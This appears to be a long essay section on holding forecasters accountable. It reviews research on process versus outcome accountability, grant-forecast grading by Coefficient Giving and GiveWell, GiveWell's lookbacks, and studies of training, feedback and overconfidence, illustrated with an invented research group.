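The largest test came from a forecasting tournament that ran for ten months in 2014 and 2015. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 people to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both. All received the same training and could forecast on up to 137 questions about world politics. Half of each process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often,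 and half on other forecasters' ratings of the written explanations.

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts in each condition and scored the averages. Halved to fit the scale used here, the Brier scores were 0.139 for outcome accountability, 0.149 for both together and 0.165 for process accountability. The advantage of outcome over process accountability grew during the tournament. Among individuals, the advantage was much smaller, about 0.009, and not significant on another measure of accuracy. Forecasters who received no feedback did worse, but they had less training and were not randomly assigned.

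Process accountability produced more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their forecasts after seeing 10.6% of the explanations written under process accountability, compared with 8.2% of those written under outcome accountability. In both conditions, the changes made readers more accurate 85% of the time.

Other studies conflict on when each approach works. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability helped with simple judgements but had no advantage with complex ones. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant difference overall. Outcome accountability was better by 0.48 standard deviations on complex tasks, and process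 accountability by 0.96 on simple ones. But results varied widely within both groups, and the classification is debatable, since it counts judging job interviews as simple. *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) found that a focus on process improved funding decisions, even though these are not simple.

Having to give reasons for a judgment may not make it more accurate. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) ran two experiments, with 144 and 110 people. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous invented insects were from features such as leg length, and some had to explain a random selection of their estimates. Those who gave explanations were no more accurate than the others, but were less confident about the estimates they had just explained.

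A small group could reasonably hold people accountable for the accuracy of their short forecasts and for the reasoning behind their large decisions. Short forecasts resemble those in the tournament because there are many of them and the answers come quickly. A decision to move half the staff happens once, and luck affects the result too much for it to be a fair test of the decision. The tournament does not justify using scores in appraisals, because its organisers set the questions and the forecasters couldn't affect the answers. Staff who forecast their own work can choose the questions and affect the answers. The group can still show people their scores, preferably on questions that someone else has written.

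### What the invented group should conclude

A reader can find the main fault in the director's entry from the entry alone. She wrote that waiting a month would use up half of the 60 days left to prepare for the consultation. But the six campaigners weren't leaving research until 4 January. The group could have waited for its pilot results on 18 December, asked its main funder about the campaign, and still moved everyone on the same day. Her reasoning about timing was therefore weak, and would have been just as weak if the bill had passed.

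The group should also follow the rule it set in advance and send all six people back to research. If the director wants to keep some of them on the campaign, she needs to write a new entry with new reasons, because the old one relied on a belief that most of her colleagues no longer share.

Several other conclusions would be tempting but premature:

- *The campaign was a mistake because the bill failed.* The director gave the bill only a 30% chance, so failure was the likeliest result. The better question is whether six percentage points were worth a year of six people's work, and the grades can't answer it.
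- *The campaign had influence because a committee invited the group to speak.* The committee may have invited every group that published draft clauses.
- *The director should lower all her 90% forecasts.* She has made three, and the two that failed probably share a cause.
- *The head of research is the better forecaster.* She was closer on the bill, at 10%, but that is one question, and both women expected it to fail.
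- *AI won't do most AI research by November 2028.* This now looks more likely than it did in November 2026, but the forecast has ten months left to run.

As its one change, the group requires a second private vote on any plan to move more than two people. This vote must come at least two weeks after the first, and after any relevant results due within a month. An exception requires a written deadline and an explanation of what the group would lose by missing it. The group will record both votes. If the second vote changes nothing in the next five large decisions, the group should reconsider the rule, since each delay has drawbacks and some deadlines will be real.

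## What funders found when they graded their own grant forecasts

The director of the invented group would need about a decade to collect enough forecasts to judge her accuracy. A large funder can make hundreds a year, because every grant comes with expectations that someone can write down. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published the results of grading its forecasts in 2022. GiveWell, which directs donations mainly to health programmes in poor countries, published its results in 2024 and has since begun longer reviews of individual grants.

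### How Coefficient Giving's staff made their forecasts

Open Philanthropy's staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to the funder's *Internal Forecasts*. Their grant proposals include a form for predictions, with columns for grading each one later (true, false or not assessed) and commenting on the grade. Prieto quotes one forecast of a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018, and another of an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant.

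Once Open Philanthropy approves a grant, the forecasts go into a database. Staff usually grade them when they consider renewing the grant, or after the due date if they don't plan to renew it. Each person can see a chart of their own calibration, with intervals showing how strong the evidence is. Open Philanthropy explained that it may never learn whether its money caused a grantee's success, but it can at least check whether events happened about as often as it predicted.

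### What the grades showed

By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 were ready to grade. They had marked 382 true and 361 false, 743 in all. The table uses the counts from the review's footnotes. Each band includes its upper end, so a forecast of exactly 90% is in the second-to-last row. The last column shows a 90% credible interval, calculated as in the director's table.

| Stated probability | True | False | Share true | Plausible long-run share |
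|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 39 | 11% | 6% to 22% |
| 10–20% | 10 | 32 | 24% | 15% to 36% |
| 20–30% | 20 | 53 | 27% | 20% to 37% |
| 30–40% | 24 | 36 | 40% | 30% to 51% |
| 40–50% | 69 | 82 | 46% | 39% to 52% |
| 50–60% | 64 | 36 | 64% | 56% to 71% |
| 60–70% | 86 | 44 | 66% | 59% to 73% |
| 70–80% | 65 | 29 | 69% | 61% to 76% |
| 80–90% | 34 | 7 | 83% | 71% to 90% |
| Above 90% | 5 | 3 | 63% | 34% to 83% |

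The bottom row is the most striking, but it contains only eight forecasts. Bad luck is still an unlikely explanation, because if each forecast had independently had a 91% chance of coming true, three or more would have failed only about 3% of the time. The data can't show how large the error is, since true success rates of 40% and 80% would both fit.

Staff were probably a little overconfident at both ends of the scale. Prieto's conclusion that they were reasonably well calibrated, except above 90% and possibly between 70% and 80%, therefore seems slightly generous. Staff made 135 forecasts that were either above 80% or no higher than 20%. If a low forecast counts as right when the event doesn't happen, 110 of these (81%) were right. Taking the middle of each band as the stated probability, about 89% should have been right. If the forecasts were independent, a gap that large would arise by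 chance less than 1% of the time, but forecasts about the same grant probably aren't independent.

The average Brier score was 0.217. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of slides for a workshop, split it into its parts:

0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (outcome variance) = 0.217.

Perfect calibration would therefore have improved the score only to 0.213. The staff's main weakness was resolution, for which the best possible figure was 0.250. They often gave similar probabilities to things that happened and things that didn't. In a quarter of the funder's programme areas, the forecasts scored no better than if staff had always said 50%.

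Other forecasters have scored better, but on different questions. Prieto reports scores of 0.21 for untrained first-year participants in Tetlock's tournament and 0.150 for the Metaculus community. Both groups could also update their forecasts as news came in, while the funder's staff made each forecast once.

### Whether better resolution is worth the effort

Muehlhauser, who wrote the funder's internal guide to forecasting, suspected that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge. Better resolution requires researching the question, but staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto was unsure whether spending much more time on each forecast would be worthwhile, since calibration is useful by itself and grant investigators have other work to do.

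This is reasonable for a routine forecast about whether a grantee will hire two researchers by July. It is less convincing when the decision to make the grant depends on the forecast, since a funder can't choose between applicants on calibration alone. The sensible compromise is to spend hours on the one or two forecasts that could change the decision and minutes on the rest.

Surprisingly, longer forecasts were about as accurate as shorter ones. About half covered two years or less, and 13% covered at least four. Prieto suggests that staff may avoid long-range questions that look hopelessly hard, or choose ones whose difficulty depends little on timing. For example, a study's results are no harder to predict if the study starts a year late. The finding therefore doesn't show that predicting four years ahead is as easy as predicting one.

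### Self-grading and missing grades

The person who wrote a forecast usually graded it too. Prieto acknowledges that staff might choose easy questions or settle doubtful cases in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. Outside graders would help, but the forecasts are often too detailed for an outsider to judge, and some of the information is confidential. Prieto also worries that outside graders could harm the funder's relationships with grantees by pressing them for answers.

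Missing grades are at least as serious a problem. Of the 1,345 forecasts ready for grading, 487 were overdue, mostly because staff were waiting for a renewal decision. If those forecasts were no better than saying 50%, the overall Brier score would worsen from 0.217 to 0.230. They could just as easily be better than average, since promising grants are more likely to stay active.

Staff had marked another 115 forecasts as "not assessed" because the wording was too vague, checking would have taken too long, a condition was never met, or the grant never happened. A further 57 had no end date, so nobody could ever mark them false.

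The 743 grades also contain less information than 743 independent grades would. If each grant had five forecasts with a correlation of 0.3, the grades would contain about as much information as 340 independent ones, which is still far more than a small group will ever have.

### GiveWell's forecasts

GiveWell's researchers had long checked individual forecasts, but they didn't examine them as a set until 2023. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. Staff were mildly overconfident at both ends of the scale. Events they thought unlikely happened slightly more often than they expected, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. In the 10–20% band, for instance, the average forecast was 17%, but 25% of the events happened. GiveWell called its score "reasonable" but didn't publish it or the number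 of forecasts in each band, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals from the article.

GiveWell learned more from the forecasts that went ungraded. Staff had often predicted the results of their own future analyses, such as a new estimate of a programme's cost-effectiveness, and then hadn't done the work by the due date. Sometimes the grant was running late, and sometimes nobody had thought carefully about when new data would arrive. GiveWell also found that its staff and the charities it funds were often too optimistic about schedules.

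GiveWell planned to train its researchers in forecasting and to repeat the analysis every year, but it does not appear to have published a second analysis. Its individual forecasts are easier to check than Coefficient Giving's because it lists them on the public page for each grant.

### Lookbacks

Since 2025, GiveWell has also published "lookbacks", which *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) describes as reviews of grants, typically two to three years after GiveWell made them. Staff collect new data, talk to the charity and others, redo the cost-effectiveness analysis, and compare the result with the original estimate. This table includes five lookbacks, with the figures GiveWell was using by June 2026.

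| Grant | What GiveWell expected | What it later estimated |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: cash for parents who vaccinate their children, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A, Nigeria (first two years) | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers, three African countries | 4.7 million people a year drinking treated water | About a third as many |
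| Against Malaria Foundation: bed nets, Democratic Republic of Congo | About 25% lower child mortality | About 25% |
| Results for Development: pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | Wider supply of amoxicillin | Supply rose from about half of clinics to 90%; cost-effectiveness about as expected |

A scored forecast is marked true or false, while in a lookback the funder measures how far off an estimate was and looks for the cause. The vaccination programme did about twice as much good per dollar as GiveWell had estimated because the cost per child fell from about $40 to $20. Some of the fall came from the charity's growth and efficiency, and some from a drop in the value of Nigeria's currency, which was luck. When GiveWell was deciding on the grant, the programme had been close to the minimum standard for funding.

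GiveWell can't build a calibration table from its lookbacks because the original estimates were single numbers without probabilities. Readers also can't work out its typical error from these cases, because it chose the first two grants partly for their size or importance and because the findings could inform upcoming decisions.

A lookback is also an estimate and can be wrong. Twelve days after publishing its first two lookbacks, GiveWell found an error in the one on vaccination. It had said that $120 million in grants had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths, and it corrected this to about 45,000. It also decided that the comparison had been misleading because part of the money was still unspent.

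Even a correctly done lookback may repeat a mistake from the original analysis. To estimate how many deaths the vaccination grant prevented, staff used the number of children enrolled and an older trial of the programme, so an error in the trial would affect both the original figure and the new one. GiveWell could check the effect of the bed nets more independently because the campaigns reached different provinces at different times. Staff compared the survival of children born just before and just after a campaign.

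GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the transcript of a public discussion, describes how staff separate bad luck from bad planning. They don't think they could have predicted that Covid-19 would delay the pneumonia programme, but they think they should have foreseen that a presidential election would delay a malaria vaccine programme in Kenya.

### The chlorine dispensers

In January 2022 GiveWell recommended up to $64.7 million for dispensers that release chlorine into people's water containers at rural water points. This grant has both scored forecasts and a lookback, so it is the best case for comparing the two.

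GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program* lists three forecasts. Staff gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 their best estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness would be at least "6x to 8x cash", meaning six to eight times the benefit of giving the money directly to poor families. They also gave 70% to each of two forecasts that they would find new countries where the programme could expand cost-effectively, one due in 2022 and the other in 2023. They couldn't grade the first forecast because they hadn't updated their analysis, and they marked the other two "No".

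These forecasts are weak by the standards described earlier. A range can't serve as a threshold, because it's unclear whether an estimate of 7x would pass. The two forecasts about new countries overlap heavily and depend partly on GiveWell's own research effort. None of the three directly measures how many people would use the dispensers, and the assumption about usage turned out to be wrong.

Grading the first forecast on time might even have falsely reassured GiveWell. According to GiveWell's *Lookback*, the charity's routine monitoring for 2023 found that 56% of people had chlorinated water, compared with the 55% GiveWell had expected. In an April 2023 update, GiveWell would probably have relied on the same monitoring and found nothing wrong.

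The first sign of a problem came in March 2024, when a separate study in Kenya that overlapped with some of the charity's villages found much less chlorine in people's water. Evidence Action then commissioned a survey of every household in 69 villages, which implied that about 40% fewer Kenyans were using the dispensers than it had believed. In its September 2025 lookback, GiveWell assumed a smaller error in Uganda and Malawi, where it had no direct evidence, and cut its cost-effectiveness estimate from 7x to 5x.

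According to its page for the grants, GiveWell had also recommended about $926,000 for independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi. The results were much worse than it had assumed. The lookback had put the number of users about 20% below the original estimate, but by June 2026 GiveWell thought the shortfall was about two-thirds. Staff believe most of the discrepancy arose because Evidence Action's surveyors didn't follow the written procedure, for example in choosing which households to visit. GiveWell decided not to renew the grant. Evidence Action announced in *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard* that it would leave Malawi and shrink its work in Uganda to 55% of its current reach.

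GiveWell was right to call its 2025 assumptions "very provisional", but the lookback was still far too optimistic. If GiveWell had given a range for the number of users, with a probability attached, readers could have checked whether its doubts were large enough. The independent surveys cost about 1.4% of the grant, and an earlier one could have saved much more.

In the lookback, GiveWell also concluded that it probably wouldn't make the same grant again at full size. The main reason is that it later had less money than expected relative to the opportunities available, so it raised its minimum from between 5x and 8x to about 10x. The higher minimum is a reason to decide differently now, but it doesn't show that the 2022 decision was careless. GiveWell's other reason is a better criticism of its original reasoning. It had wanted to test whether the charity could expand, and it now thinks a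 smaller grant could have done that.

### Asking outside forecasters

GiveWell has tried several ways of getting forecasts from outsiders. In 2024 it posted some of its questions on Metaculus, offered $2,250 in prizes for useful comments, and reported that the winners provided information its staff hadn't seen.

GiveWell made a larger attempt when the US government froze much of its foreign aid in early 2025. It paid $72,000, half the total cost, for Good Judgment's superforecasters to answer six questions about future aid (GiveWell, 2025). Staff also forecast a 20% chance that the purchase would lead to at least one different grant decision by March 2026. GiveWell's page on the agreement gives no result for that forecast.

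GiveWell then compared those answers with forecasts from its own staff, outside experts, Metaculus users and an AI model using GiveWell's notes. The table shows the average or median forecast of US health aid spending as a share of its 2024 level (GiveWell, 2025).

| Forecasters | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff | 45% | 36% |
| Outside experts | 55% | 52% |
| Superforecasters | Not asked | 52% |
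| AI model | 75% | 68% |
| Metaculus users (only four) | 78% | 71% |

GiveWell's staff were the most pessimistic group in both years. In a recorded conversation from December 2025, its research director, Teryn Maddox, said cuts to most life-saving prevention programmes had so far been "relatively limited" (GiveWell, 2025). Most of that funding had returned, and Congress had approved the same total for 2026. Maddox expected future health aid to be between 50% and 100% of its past level. The staff's average forecast of 36% therefore looks too low, although nobody has formally graded it and the government may spend less than Congress approved.

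The staff's pessimism is understandable, since they were talking every day to charities that had lost their funding. Maddox recalled wanting to turn the organisation towards a hypothetical worst case and called the urge to do something "almost like a coping mechanism". GiveWell mostly resisted that urge. Some teams hardly changed their work, and early emergency grants went mainly to malaria, which staff already understood. A few hundred thousand dollars for planning kept malaria prevention on schedule in six countries. But Maddox regretted spending too long on a precise estimate of deaths in a refugee camp when rougher checks already suggested the grant was worthwhile.

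### Whether grading improved later forecasts or grants

Neither funder has shown that grading made its forecasts more accurate. Prieto's slides, which followed six years of recording forecasts, include the remark that "we don't seem to be getting more accurate over time". This is only weak evidence against grading, because the grants and questions changed during those years and many grades arrived late. GiveWell has published one set of results, so it has no trend to report. Neither funder compared staff who saw their scores with similar staff who didn't.

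Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published another accuracy review since 2022. It closed its fund for outside forecasting projects in March 2026 but says its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants.

The link between scores and decisions is weak too. Prieto reported that some colleagues saw little value in writing forecasts, partly because the forecasts were disconnected from decisions. Brier scores also give a trivial forecast the same weight as a crucial one. Prieto wondered whether staff should make fewer forecasts about individual grants and more about broad strategic questions.

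Lookbacks have a clearer effect on what GiveWell does. GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that GiveWell renewed its support for the charity Fortify Health with $10 million over two years, after a lookback found it had underestimated a 2021 grant to the charity. Staff now speak to more local officials before making a grant and are more cautious about noisy data from individual Nigerian states. The dispenser surveys influenced a decision to stop funding a programme. These changes seem sensible, but GiveWell will need to look back at the newer grants to find out whether they were better.

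### What an AI safety funder could use

An AI safety funder can't learn from these results how accurate its own forecasts are. Prieto gives no separate score for Coefficient Giving's AI grants, and GiveWell's lookbacks concern health programmes, where staff can at least count children or test water.

The closest comparison is the pneumonia grant in Tanzania, because it funded advice to a government that already wanted to improve its supply of amoxicillin. GiveWell estimated what would have happened without the grant by tracking medicines it did not target. Their supply also rose, but more slowly. A staff member also interviewed officials, who said the advisers had improved the government's forecasts of how much amoxicillin it would need. GiveWell regards this as useful evidence but far from proof.

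The invented director could do something similar for her campaign. In November 2026 she could list five other changes to the AI bill that outside groups wanted but her own group did not plan to work on, then forecast how many would get into the draft. If most of them got in and compulsory testing didn't, she could hardly blame the government's general reluctance to regulate. If compulsory testing got in along with all five, she would have little reason to credit the six people who left research.

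## Whether feedback and training reduce overconfidence

We can't tell from the funders' grades whether feedback makes people less overconfident. Psychologists and economists have studied the question with far more people, but their results seem to conflict. In one project, an hour of training roughly halved forecasters' overconfidence for most of a year. But finance chiefs whose forecasts had repeatedly missed kept giving ranges that were much too narrow, and chess players with public ratings still overestimated their own skill.

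### Training and teams in the Good Judgment Project

The best evidence for training comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the IARPA forecasting tournament. Its volunteers forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of about 45 minutes, and some to online teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The course taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

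*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) measured overconfidence in 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 people over three years. It compared the probabilities forecasters gave to the outcomes they thought most likely with how often those outcomes happened.

The Brier scores in the table come from Mellers and colleagues, who reported them for the middle two weeks of each question in the second year. The scores are halved to fit the scale used here. The other columns come from Moore and colleagues, who left out the elite teams.

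| How people worked | Brier score | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.195 | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 0.180 | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.160 | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 0.140 | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |
| In an elite team | 0.095 | – | – | – |

Training mainly lowered people's confidence, while working in teams mainly improved their accuracy. Calibration improved by a large proportion but a small absolute amount, because these volunteers were only slightly overconfident to begin with. Moore and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which overconfidence averaged 9 points.

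The volunteers were least reliable when they felt certain. Outcomes they called 100% likely happened 84% of the time, while those they called 95% likely happened 90% of the time. Forecasts in a decision journal are nearly always made early, and Mellers and colleagues report that forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time.

The benefits of training lasted through all four years of the tournament. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared trained and untrained people in each year and found that training improved Brier scores by 6% to 12%. They counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions that year, so a little of the gain may reflect who stayed active.

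### What keeping score contributed

Everyone in these experiments received feedback. Once ten questions had closed, each volunteer could see an average Brier score and a ranking, which the project updated whenever another question closed. The experiments therefore measure what training and teams added to feedback. They can't show the effect of feedback alone, because no randomly chosen group went without it.

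Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between newcomers and forecasters with two or three years in the tournament, who should have done better if seeing their scores had improved their calibration. Chang, Chen and colleagues also found that a previous year in the tournament brought no significant gain in accuracy. One possible reason is that a forecaster can learn from her average Brier score that she is doing worse than others, but not whether she is too sure, too cautious or badly informed.

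People who forecast the same question more often had better scores, which Chang, Chen and colleagues interpret as a benefit of practice. But someone who returns to a question also has more recent information, so it is hard to know how much the practice helped.

Chang, Chen and colleagues also have a small amount of data on something like a journal review. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could label their written explanations with the principles they had used, and they labelled 88 explanations "post-mortem analysis". The forecasts behind these explanations had an average penalty about two and a half times that of all labelled forecasts. The researchers point out that people usually hold post-mortems after a bad forecast, so this probably doesn't mean that reviewing mistakes is harmful.

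Selection explains much of the elite teams' score of 0.095. At the end of the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters in five teams of twelve. It kept no similar group of top forecasters in ordinary teams, so nobody can separate the elite forecasters' talent from the effect of working together. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members.

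Luck can't explain much of the elite forecasters' success, because lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that the elite group did not slip back in either of two consecutive years. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the project's participants, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy, and a journal is unlikely to supply any of these.

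Scores can therefore be useful even if forecasters learn nothing from them, because an organisation can use them to decide whose forecasts to trust. This works best with thousands of volunteers and a hundred questions a year. A group of twelve has too few people and questions for it.

### A two-minute warning

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested people with more at stake in their work. At four military colleges, 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 estimates of how likely statements were to be true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

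Statements that the officials called 90% likely were true about 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty.

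Before the survey began, Friedman randomly chose some officials to read a short account of how earlier groups had done, with a calibration chart and an explanation that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. They spent an average of two minutes on it. The 689 who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who didn't. The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, and nearly all of it came from greater caution. The readers' answers were on average 23 percentage points from 50%, compared with 28 for the others.

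This is a good result for two minutes of reading, but the readers still did worse than if they had always said 50%. They also took only one survey, so the effect may have worn off by the next day. Because they read about other people's mistakes, the experiment shows the value of a warning but doesn't test the value of seeing one's own record.

The result is a little surprising, because Chang, Chen and colleagues had concluded from earlier research that telling people about biases does little by itself. Perhaps Friedman's warning worked because it included data on people much like its readers and showed which way they should adjust their estimates. The same warning would do harm in a group whose members were already calibrated.

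Friedman also found a bias that a group can check for without waiting for outcomes. For 280 questions, half the officials judged a statement, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half judged its opposite. The two average probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110%. The director could ask half her staff for the chance that the bill will include compulsory testing, and the other half for the chance that it won't. If the averages add up to much more than 100%, her staff are probably agreeing too readily with whatever statement they are given.

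Longer training based on people's own results has a mixed record. Moore and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which people had 45 minutes of training and then 22 hour-long test sessions, and another with six two-hour sessions. Both reduced overconfidence, but the benefits faded and carried over only partly to other tasks. More recently, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice ran a tournament in which 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, which they call an exploratory study, reports that less than half an hour with the more challenging version of the app modestly reduced overconfidence.

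### Finance chiefs who kept missing

Overconfidence in ranges seems harder to correct. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) analysed 14,800 forecasts of the US stock market's return over the next year, taken from a quarterly survey of chief financial officers. Each officer gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The actual return should have landed between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so 31.5% of the time.

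Their best guesses averaged about 5%, as did the actual returns, but their ranges were too narrow. The ranges averaged 14.3 percentage points wide, while a range covering the middle 80% of annual returns since 1950 would have been 40.6 points wide.

Because many officers answered the survey repeatedly, Boutros and colleagues could see how they reacted to a miss. On average, officers widened their next range by about 15%, or 2 percentage points. At that rate, an officer would need nine misses to reach a sensible width. But officers reacted less with experience, adding 3 points after their first miss and nothing after their ninth. Those with the worst calibration at the start learned least, widening their ranges by 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the best calibrated.

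Boutros and colleagues show that this pattern roughly fits someone who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, but starts out far too sure of how much the market moves. Such a person, who need not be vain, treats a miss as a minor surprise and adjusts a little. Each further year of data makes them surer of their new estimate, so they adjust less the next time.

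An officer who had looked up the market's history before the first survey could have written a good range immediately, from about −12% to about 28%, without first learning from misses. This is a strong argument for starting from base rates and for correcting ranges by a formula instead of widening them by feel after each miss.

This evidence is weaker because everyone was forecasting the same number, so a single event could make them all miss. The financial crisis did this to all 280 officers in the first survey of 2008. But too few returns fell within the forecast ranges in good periods as well as bad ones. The share that did was 36.8% in the surveys up to mid-2011 and 24.0% in later surveys.

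### Players who know how good they are

Tournament chess players get some of the clearest feedback available. Each player has an official, public Elo rating that rises after good results and falls after bad ones. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 players from 22 countries who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years.

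On average, these players put their true ability 89 points above their rating. By the usual Elo formula, a player with an advantage of *D* points should expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

of the available points, which is 63% when *D* is 89. So the typical player expected to beat an opponent with the same rating fairly comfortably. About 60% thought their rating was too low, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, four times as many as thought it was too high.

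Some of these players might have been right, since a rating can lag behind an improving player's ability, but Heck and colleagues found that a year later only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, while top-rated players were calibrated. This doesn't prove that feedback works on the best players, because they have less room to overrate themselves. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in tournaments*, had earlier found that both chess and poker players overestimated how well they would do in a tournament, although the chess players' guesses were better than random.

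*Unskilled and optimistic* (Simons, 2013) provides the strongest evidence against keeping score as a way to reduce overconfidence. Over two months, members of a local bridge club predicted their results before each session and afterwards learned how accurate their predictions had been. They knew how skilled they were compared with other members, and they remembered their past results without bias. But they remained overconfident, especially the weaker players.

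The main argument for a journal is that people remember their results as better than they were. These players didn't, so a written record would have told them little they didn't already know. Simons suggests that people can know their past performance well and still expect to do better this time.

### Analysts who were not sure enough

Some professionals are underconfident instead. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had written over about six years, mainly on the Middle East. The forecasts were well calibrated and separated likely events from unlikely ones very well, but the analysts were somewhat underconfident, since the events they thought likely happened even more often than they said. The follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same pattern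 in a larger set of forecasts. It had to convert words such as "likely" into numbers, so the size of the underconfidence depends partly on the conversion.

People are usually most overconfident about hard questions, but the Canadian analysts were most underconfident about them. Mandel and Barnes, writing in *Policy Options*, attribute this to pressure to get the important calls right. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) offers the same explanation for why forecasts that mattered more to policy were also more underconfident. Analysts may have to explain a failed confident forecast to a minister, but few people complain about an overly cautious one.

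These findings don't contradict Friedman's. His officials answered dozens of questions quickly and faced no consequences if they were wrong, while the Canadian forecasts came from finished intelligence reports. Intelligence judgements can still be overconfident. Friedman cites a study of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were quite overconfident at first and improved over the years.

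A group should therefore find out which way its members err before it tries to correct them. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, worry that telling all analysts to beware of overconfidence will make them underconfident and their reports less informative. In the invented group, a general warning might have brought the director's 90% forecasts down to 80%. It might also have raised the head of research's forecast for the bill from 10% to 20%, which would have made her score worse.

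Feedback can also lower people's confidence in judgments that are correct. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* compared 34 junior doctors who received feedback on their diagnoses with 35 who didn't, and found no significant difference in calibration. In an exploratory analysis, the doctors who received feedback were less confident about the diagnoses they got right, but hardly less confident about the ones they got wrong.

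### Why the results differ

People seem to judge the outside world better than they judge themselves. Expert bridge players are well calibrated when they estimate their chances of making a particular contract, according to a 1987 study that Mellers and colleagues cite, whereas Simons's club players were overconfident about their results for a whole session. A contract depends on the cards in front of the player, while a session result more closely reflects the player's ability. The comparison is imperfect, though, because experts may be better at both kinds of estimate.

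The same optimism affects professionals who forecast their own projects. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, researchers gave their own trials an average 72.2% chance of closing on time, but only 13.4% did. Their Brier score was 0.52, more than twice as bad as always predicting 50%. Predicting the actual rate of on-time closure for every trial would have scored 0.14. The researchers were better at predicting whether the treatment would succeed, giving an average chance of 59.6%, compared with an actual success rate of 43.3%.

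Self-image can't explain all overconfidence, however. Finance chiefs' ranges for the stock market's return were among the worst judgements in any of these studies, even though the return doesn't reflect their ability. Too little practice may be the reason. The average Good Judgment Project volunteer forecast 65 questions, which covered elections, wars and treaties. A finance chief who answered every survey would have had four results a year, all about the same market. It is also easy to blame a miss on an unusual year.

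Practice also isn't enough without the right kind of feedback. A chess player may have thousands of game results, but nobody scores the player's belief that their rating is 89 points too low. A finance chief can easily look up the market's return, but has to remember the range they forecast last year to learn anything from it. A calibration table puts forecasts and outcomes together, so it ought to work better, but the evidence for this is thin. Simons's players got feedback on their predictions and remained overconfident. However, they received it one session at a time, and might have found a table of twenty sessions harder to explain away.

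Overconfidence also varies with time horizon and expertise. Moore and colleagues compare their volunteers with the political experts in Tetlock's earlier research, who were 12 points overconfident on average. Experts who forecast long-term outcomes in their own field were more than 20 points overconfident, compared with about 3 points for people who forecast short-term outcomes outside their field.

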